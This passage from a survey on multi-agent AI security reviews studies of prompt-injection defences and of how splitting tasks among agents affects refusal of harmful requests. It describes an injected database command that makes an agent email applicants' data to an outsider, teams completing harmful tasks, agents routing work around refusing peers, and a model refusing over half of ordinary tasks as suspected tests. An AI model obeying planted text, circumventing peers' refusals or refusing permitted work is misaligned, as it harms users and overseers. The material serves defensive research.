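*CaMeL* (Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, 2025) implements this pattern. The Planner writes its plan as a restricted Python program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the software that runs the program labels the values the Reader extracts. Security policies can use these labels to block a tool call, such as one that would email private data to someone not allowed to see it.

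Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, take a different approach that needs no division into roles. A language model turns the user's request into rules about which tools the agent may call and with what values. For example, the agent may send Slack messages, but only to Alice. The model can propose new rules as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the software accepts a new policy P′ automatically only when

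A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

In other words, the agent can lose permissions automatically but needs approval to gain any. Only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack, some with planted instructions. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In this test, every change to the rules was approved automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules, no attacks succeeded.

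In *Kairos*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) compared several defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Their own system, also called Kairos, runs the agent in an isolated environment and controls what leaves it. Rules settle most actions immediately. Kairos holds doubtful ones, such as a file change suggested by a web page, while the agent keeps working. A separate language model or a person later decides whether to release them, so the agent cannot approve them itself.

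| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Marking untrusted text as data | 49.2% | 81.7% | 54.2% |
| Repeating the user's request | 44.6% | 87.6% | 63.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL with its policies | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

Defences that only changed the prompt made little difference. CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. Progent did worse here than in Shi and colleagues' tests, which used a different model and test program.

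Kairos had the best balance, although its designers ran the comparison themselves and tested each version only once. To see what holding actions for a later decision contributed, they tried refusing every action that the rules did not clearly allow. Attack success hardly changed, but ordinary task completion fell from 85.1% to 42.7%. The rules therefore provided most of the security, and holding actions let the system complete useful work that strict rules would have blocked.

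Attackers succeed more often when they adapt to a defence. In a test with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, an attacking model could revise its planted text over several rounds. Its attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence, 8.8% with Kairos and 7.7% with Progent.

CaMeL's particular design may account for some of the drop in the number of tasks it completes. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed. Their own agent, whose checks were always on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without those checks and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. They also showed that CaMeL's labels can lose track of a secret in some programs, and they proved by computer that their own system's labels don't have this flaw under stated assumptions.

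### Why splitting tools among agents is not enough

A hijacked agent limited to its role's tools can still pass planted text to an agent with more dangerous tools. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested this by dividing AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under an orchestrator. The office tasks, for example, had separate agents for email, the calendar and files.

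They compared this team with one where every agent used CaMeL, and with *multi-CaMeL*, which also protects the messages between agents. They did not turn on CaMeL's optional policies.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, tools split only | Tasks completed, tools split only | Tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
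| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |

With GPT-4.1, more than a third of attacks succeeded even though the team's specialised agents had separate tools. Using CaMeL in each agent cut this to 0.5%, and multi-CaMeL cut it to zero. Averaged over five models, the success rates for the three setups were 12.9%, 0.2% and 0.0%. The attack tests did not include an undivided agent, so they do not show how much the split itself helped.

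When each agent ran CaMeL, the few attacks that succeeded all worked because one agent trusted what another had passed on. In one demonstration, a user asked a team of agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An SQL Agent fetched the records from a database, the Orchestrator had them summarised, and a Notification Agent sent the message. Someone had planted a command in the database. The SQL Agent and the Orchestrator treated it as data, but the Orchestrator then put the summary into its instructions to the Notification Agent, which treated everything from the Orchestrator as an order and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

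Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that this weakness is general. If a hierarchy has at least two agents and any tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data influence an agent's plan, even if each agent is secure on its own. The proof assumes that agents can pass tool results to one another, as they do in most useful teams.

Multi-CaMeL solves the problem with separate channels for instructions and data. The Orchestrator can tell the Notification Agent to "send the summary to the recipient", but it passes the summary as a variable that the receiving agent's planner cannot read. Software rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output, a guarantee that a rule in the Orchestrator's prompt could not give.

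Stronger models lost less task success under the protocol. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because they looked like security tests. On the other 45, its success fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. GPT-5.5 lost 20.6 points and gained no measured security, since no attack had succeeded against it without the protocol. It may still be vulnerable, because Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model.

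### False values in valid fields

In the invoice example, a fooled Reader might return $4,800 instead of $480. A typed interface would accept the wrong amount, but the software could compare it with the purchase order, as Clark and Wilson's companies compared their records with their stock.

Such checks can also block legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a system that allowed payments only to a list of known payees. The list blocked transfers to attackers' accounts, but ordinary task completion fell from 100% to 80% because it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. One of the two models tested had resisted every attack without the list, so the list made that model less useful without stopping any attack that would have succeeded.

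Checks on where an action goes also miss harmful content sent to a permitted place. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) tested a policy program by replaying the tool calls needed for AgentDojo's tasks and attacks. The program allowed 91 of 97 ordinary tasks. It blocked 99.3% of the attackers' goals in banking but only 65.8% in travel. An attacker in travel might want a favourable hotel review or a false calendar entry, neither of which involves a suspicious recipient.

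Free text is especially hard to check. The Reader that drafts the reply has no tools, but it could mislead the supplier or reveal something from the delivery schedule. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest asking the user to approve emails before an agent sends them, but warn that tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions and that even careful ones can miss hidden information.

Separation also offers little protection when the task permits the harmful action. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product over other valid choices.

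### Permissions that outlive their purpose

Once an agent has paid an invoice, it no longer needs the payment tool. If it keeps permission to use the tool, text in the next email could trick the agent into misusing it. A state machine can withdraw a tool when the stage that needs it ends, but some permissions are credentials that other computers accept until they expire, even after the tool is withdrawn.

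An agent can do a lot of damage in that time. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates the number of unauthorised calls that an agent could make after the owner cancels its permission as

N = v · T

Up to v × T unauthorised calls can be made before a credential expires, where v is the number of calls per second and T is how many seconds the credential remains valid. With a 60-second credential, a person making one call a second could make 60 unauthorised calls, while an agent making 100 a second could make 6,000. Sending a cancellation message immediately helps, but if it takes five seconds to arrive, the agent can still make 500 calls.

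Parakhin proposes credentials that expire after a fixed number of uses, n. However fast the agent works, it can then make at most n more calls before it has to request a new credential. In a simulation with n = 50, the agent made 50 calls, but this result follows directly from the formula and does not show how the method would perform in a real attack. The limit applies to each credential separately, so a team with 20 such credentials could make up to 1,000 calls. The number of calls is also a poor measure of harm, since one payment can do more damage than thousands of searches. A payment credential could reasonably expire after a single use.

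Cancelling permissions is harder when the agents have different owners. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that an organisation can control every agent in its own system but not the other organisations' agents that they work with.

### The cost in flexibility

A Planner that commits to a plan before seeing any data can't respond to anything it did not anticipate. This caused most of the failures on ordinary tasks under CaMeL and multi-CaMeL. In several industrial maintenance tasks, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones instead. The Orchestrator had already written its program, which continued with the wrong data. This supports premise B3, because the designer had made the team secure by removing its ability to change its plan.

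Some tasks cannot be planned in advance. Shi and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The agent has to follow instructions in the email, which the strictest designs prevent. Progent can request approval when the list requires a new tool. Kairos lets its second model decide, but the adaptive attacks that still succeeded against it targeted tasks like this, in which the user had told the agent to act on a document.

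Hempel and colleagues also report results for open-ended tasks, in which agents discover what to do as they go. With no attack, an undefended GPT-4o agent completed 53.3% of these tasks, against 51.7% with Kairos and 6.7% with Progent. Either defence reduced attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%. Under attack, the undefended agent completed 55.5% of the tasks, against 37.1% with Kairos, because later steps often depended on actions that Kairos was still holding.

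The choice of rules also affects how many ordinary tasks an agent can complete. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a GPT-4o agent completed 33.2% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks under a strict policy that tracked all information flows, and 62.5% under a policy based on where data came from.

Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. Suppose a fraction a of tasks contain an attack, a completed task is worth 1 and a successful attack does harm H. The average value of a task is then

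(1 − a) · U + a · (U_a − S · H)

Here U is the completion rate without an attack, U_a the completion rate under attack and S the attack success rate. With the GPT-4.1 figures from Hempel and colleagues and attacks on 1% of tasks, CaMeL is better than no defence only if a successful attack does at least 95 times as much harm as a completed task does good. For Progent, the threshold is about 13 times. A stolen payment could easily do that much harm, but a misleading newsletter summary probably would not.

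The protection in all these designs comes from permissions and control over information, not from role prompts. Progent and Kairos protected single agents, which had no roles to separate. In the team with specialised roles and separate tools, planted text still passed from agent to agent. When Shi and colleagues built a similar team with a coordinator and six specialists, attacks succeeded only slightly less often than against single agents. Progent's rules, applied to the whole team, then stopped over 95% of the attacks that had succeeded.

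Garby and colleagues argue that even the split between a Planner and a Reader need not be fixed. In their system, a program can start an isolated conversation whenever it needs to read untrusted data, and labels on the data keep the results away from sensitive tools. A multi-agent system could in principle let its agents choose their own roles similarly, as long as software still controlled which data could influence which actions.

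## Divided tasks and the refusal of harmful requests

Keeping an email away from the Planner makes the team harder for an outsider to hijack. But harmful instructions can also come from the user, and then hiding parts of the task from the agents may be dangerous. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as writing a fraudulent email, yet an agent that only has to fill in one box on a web page may not recognize that it is helping with such a request.

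It is also plausible that a team is safer, because each extra agent is another chance for a refusal. Suppose each agent refuses a harmful request with probability r, independently of the others, and one refusal stops the work. The chance that all n agents comply is then

(1 − r)^n

With r = 0.75, a single agent complies 25% of the time and a team of four only 0.4% of the time.

Dividing a task among agents makes refusal of harmful requests more reliable only if every agent sees enough of the request to recognise the harm. Agents running on the same model are also unlikely to refuse independently of one another. Even when an agent does refuse, the refusal has to be binding, so that other agents can't work around it. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), teams of agents wrote business proposals by email. When some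 agents refused to take part, the others stopped writing to them and passed their work to more willing agents.

### A test of 13 designs

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson et al., 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how a team's design affects its response to malicious users. The study adapted three sets of other researchers' harmful requests for single agents: 100 tasks in a web browser, 44 on a desktop computer and 160 that ask for malicious code. It tested 13 designs with GPT-4o in all three settings, and five other models in some of them. No agent's prompt mentioned safety, so any refusal came from the model's training.

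Each run had one of four outcomes. In a *planning refusal*, the team refuses before it starts. In an *execution refusal*, an agent refuses work that another agent has given it. In a *harmful action*, the team does something harmful but does not finish the task. In *completed harm*, the worst outcome, the team finishes the task.

In six of the designs, an orchestrator directed either one executor or several specialists with different tools. A specialist saw only the orchestrator's message, not the user's request. The table shows the GPT-4o results as percentages of harmful tasks.

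| Design | Browser: planning refusal | Browser: completed harm | Code: planning refusal | Code: execution refusal | Code: completed harm | Desktop: completed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75.0 | 10.0 | 84.4 | 2.5 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| One executor, general plan | 94.0 | 5.0 | 53.1 | 11.9 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| One executor, detailed plan | 90.0 | 5.0 | 47.5 | 13.8 | 23.1 | 4.5 |
| One executor, step by step | 82.0 | 3.0 | 37.5 | 16.9 | 25.0 | 2.3 |
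| Two specialists | 40.0 | 38.0 | 14.4 | 35.6 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Three specialists | 43.0 | 27.0 | 13.8 | 38.8 | 23.8 | 6.8 |
| Four specialists | 45.0 | 31.0 | 25.6 | 31.9 | 17.5 | 9.1 |

On browser tasks, the rate of completed harm was 10% with a single agent, 5% when one executor was added, and 38% with two specialists. The drop to 5% could be due to chance, but the rise to 38% is far too large for that. The two-specialist team refused less often and completed a larger share of the tasks that no agent refused, 38 of 58 compared with the single agent's 10 of 24.

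The browser specialists refused at most 5% of the tasks, and they may have seen too little of each request to recognise the harm. Lost context doesn't explain why planning refusals fell from 94% with one executor to 40% with two specialists, because the orchestrator saw the full request in all six designs. The experiment doesn't show why the orchestrator refused less often when it directed specialists.

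On code tasks, even simple delegation led agents to complete more harmful requests. Completions peaked with two specialists and fell with more. The extra agents did provide some protection, since the team with two specialists let 86% of requests past the planning stage but refused about 42% of those during execution. The code specialists had jobs such as design and review, so they probably saw more of a program's purpose than a browser specialist saw of an email's. However, their refusals did not make up for the refusals lost at the planning stage.

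The desktop results are too few to interpret, since 4.5% is two tasks and 9.1% is four.

On 42 harmless browser tasks, the teams of specialists succeeded 95% to 98% of the time, compared with 93% for the single agent. A designer who tested only for accuracy would have chosen the specialists without seeing the danger.

### Topology and shared memory

Hagag and colleagues also arranged four specialists in a chain and in a *mesh*, a flat team in which any agent can delegate to any other. As with the spread of errors, no topology was best everywhere.

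| Topology | Browser: completed harm | Browser: harmless tasks completed | Code: completed harm | Desktop: completed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31.0% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The star was the riskiest team on browser tasks but the safest on code tasks. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the mesh did well in the browser because all its agents could see the overall goal, so any of them could refuse. They think the chain did badly on code because a harmful request looks like an ordinary specification by the time it reaches the later agents. This doesn't explain why agents refused only 8.1% of requests at the planning stage, since the first agent in a chain presumably starts from the original request. Changing the topology also removed the orchestrator and changed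 what each agent could see, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes.

The mesh was the safest design in this comparison for browser tasks, but it had the lowest accuracy on ordinary tasks. This accuracy gap largely disappeared when the agents shared a memory of all their actions, observations and reasoning. The mesh then completed 97.6% of the harmless tasks, and its rate of completed harm was 8%.

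Shared memory did not make the star safer, as it should have if lost context were the main problem. Completed harm rose from 31% to 33% in the browser and from 17.5% to 23.8% on code. The mesh became safer on code, where completed harm fell from 20.6% to 15.0%, but not on the desktop, where it rose from 13.6% to 18.2%. However, a record of past actions is not the same as the user's request, and it may reveal the purpose only after much of the work is done. It can also help agents finish harmful tasks, as it does harmless ones.

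### The effect of the model

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the design. The table shows completed harm on the browser tasks.

| Model | One agent | Two specialists | Four specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 40% | 37% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 42% | 35% |

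GPT-5.4 stayed at 3% or below in every browser design. It completed no harmful code tasks under any division of roles, but it completed 2 of 160 in the chain and 1 in a version of the mesh. Hagag and colleagues attribute these low rates to stronger safety training, which may help a model recognise harm when it sees only part of a task.

Testing the weaker models only as single agents would have been misleading. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL looked much safer than Llama in those tests, but all three completed about 40% of the harmful tasks when the work was divided between two specialists.

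GPT-5.4 completed few harmful tasks, but it also started some that it did not finish. With one executor and a detailed plan, it took at least one harmful action in 28 of the 100 browser tasks, compared with 3 when it worked alone. On the desktop, it completed 5 of 44 harmful tasks alone, 7 with simple delegation and 3 with four specialists. These counts are too small to show a trend.

Small differences throughout the study are uncertain because language models scored the outcomes. After correcting the errors they had found, the researchers checked 10% of the remaining logs and disagreed with 7% of those scores. They fixed these, but the unchecked logs probably contain similar mistakes.

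The results apply only to malicious users, and prompt injection may interact with a team's design differently. None of the teams had a monitoring agent or a program that checked the work against a safety policy, and either might have caught requests that the specialists missed. Hagag and colleagues offer explanations for individual results but have no theory that predicts whether a new design will be safer or riskier, so they recommend testing each system in the setting where people will use it.

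### Is lost context the cause?

Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, tested lost context more directly. Their 300 computer tasks start from harmless instructions, but carrying them out can cause harm, for example when a website turns out to be a phishing page. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in at least one of three runs on 73.0% of tasks when it worked alone and on 92.7% when it operated the computer for a GPT-5 orchestrator.

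The researchers then chose 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused alone but carried out in the team. They reran Sonnet alone on these tasks, giving it either the user's instruction or the orchestrator's full list of subtasks. It caused harm in 27.9% of tasks with the instruction and 79.1% with the list. The model and the number of agents stayed the same, so the difference must have come from how the task was described.

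Even with the full list of subtasks, Sonnet caused harm in 86.1% of tasks when it tried to infer the user's original goal from the list and acted on that inference. The orchestrator's rewording had apparently removed the details that would have revealed the danger. The gap is probably smaller for typical tasks, because Ding and colleagues chose tasks on which the team had already failed.

Nearly all of the team's refusals came from the orchestrator, before it delegated anything. In a separate test of 80 tasks, the orchestrator refused 5 when it planned two steps at a time and 15 when it had to hand over the whole job at once. This suggests that an orchestrator is more likely to notice danger when it considers the entire task.

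*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest independent test of Hagag and colleagues' findings on delegation. It tested six models on 49 harmful requests, first alone and then in pairs of agents running the same model. In each pair, a principal could delegate to a subordinate that saw only the principal's instruction.

| Model | Carried out in full, alone | Carried out in full, pair |
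|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5% | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 4.1% |

With Claude, the subordinate agent worked as an extra safeguard. The principal refused 71.4% of the requests, and the subordinate refused another 24.5%. With DeepSeek and Qwen, the principal refused far less often than the same model did alone, even though the principal saw the whole request. GPT-4o's orchestrator behaved similarly when it had browser specialists to direct.

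The experiment probably overstates the effect of delegation. The principal's prompt pressured it to finish the task, for example by setting a deadline, but the single agent was under no such pressure. When Ying and colleagues removed the pressure, DeepSeek's rate in the pair fell to 46.9%, still higher than its rate alone. The rate also counted tasks in which the subordinate fully carried out its instruction, even if the principal had removed the harmful part. GPT-5's principal passed on clearly harmful instructions in only 2% of tasks, so some of the work counted in its subordinate's 36.7% rate may have been harmless. This matters less for DeepSeek, whose principal passed on the harmful intent 65.3% of the time.

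Ying and colleagues also warned the principal that it would be held responsible for the subordinate's actions. DeepSeek's rate fell from 77.6% to 22.5%, but GPT-5's rose from 36.7% to 53.1%. A safety instruction in the subordinate's prompt helped DeepSeek a little but didn't help GPT-5. A safeguard that works with one model may not work with another.

### Showing every agent the overall goal

If agents comply with harmful requests because they lose track of what was asked, repeating the request should make them refuse more often. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma et al., 2026) tested this with single agents that answer questions about images. Giving 11 models tools, such as one for zooming in, raised the average share of harmful requests they failed to refuse from 32.3% to 38.0%, and failures became more common as the number of tool calls grew. Repeating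 the original request and image just before the final answer lowered the failure rate by 7.6% on average.

This suggests that an agent can lose track of a harmful purpose even when the request is still in its context. A single agent with a long record can therefore have the same problem, although the effect was much smaller than the largest effects in the team experiments.

Showing every agent the user's request does not have to weaken the defences against prompt injection, because the request does not come from an outsider. A specialist agent could know the purpose of its work and still have access to only one tool.

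However, knowing the goal may not be enough. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) studied this with a manager, eight coders and a non-malicious user. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but it could not do both. In each run, all the agents used the same Claude model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five models.

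Averaged across the models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the team's. The team gained 15 points when the manager wrote down the safety requirements and shared them with every coder. It gained 26 points when one coder was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file, and 32 points with both changes. Reviews by other agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

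The records suggest that the safety lead helped more than the document because it got the team to check and fix the finished program. Agents in the ordinary team were less likely than a single agent to test the program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between the single agent and the team and 76% of the improvement from the safety lead, but only 6% of the document's effect. Srinivasan and colleagues think the document worked by making the coders more cautious.

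The safety lead is a fixed role, but its work spans the other coders' jobs. Its success supports premise B2, that agents need authority as well as information to fix problems outside their own work.

Stronger models did not reliably close the gap. Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on the sepsis task, at about 59 points. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, it had the smallest gap, at 3 points. GPT-5.4's resistance to malicious users is therefore weak evidence that better models will also protect a team whose user means no harm.
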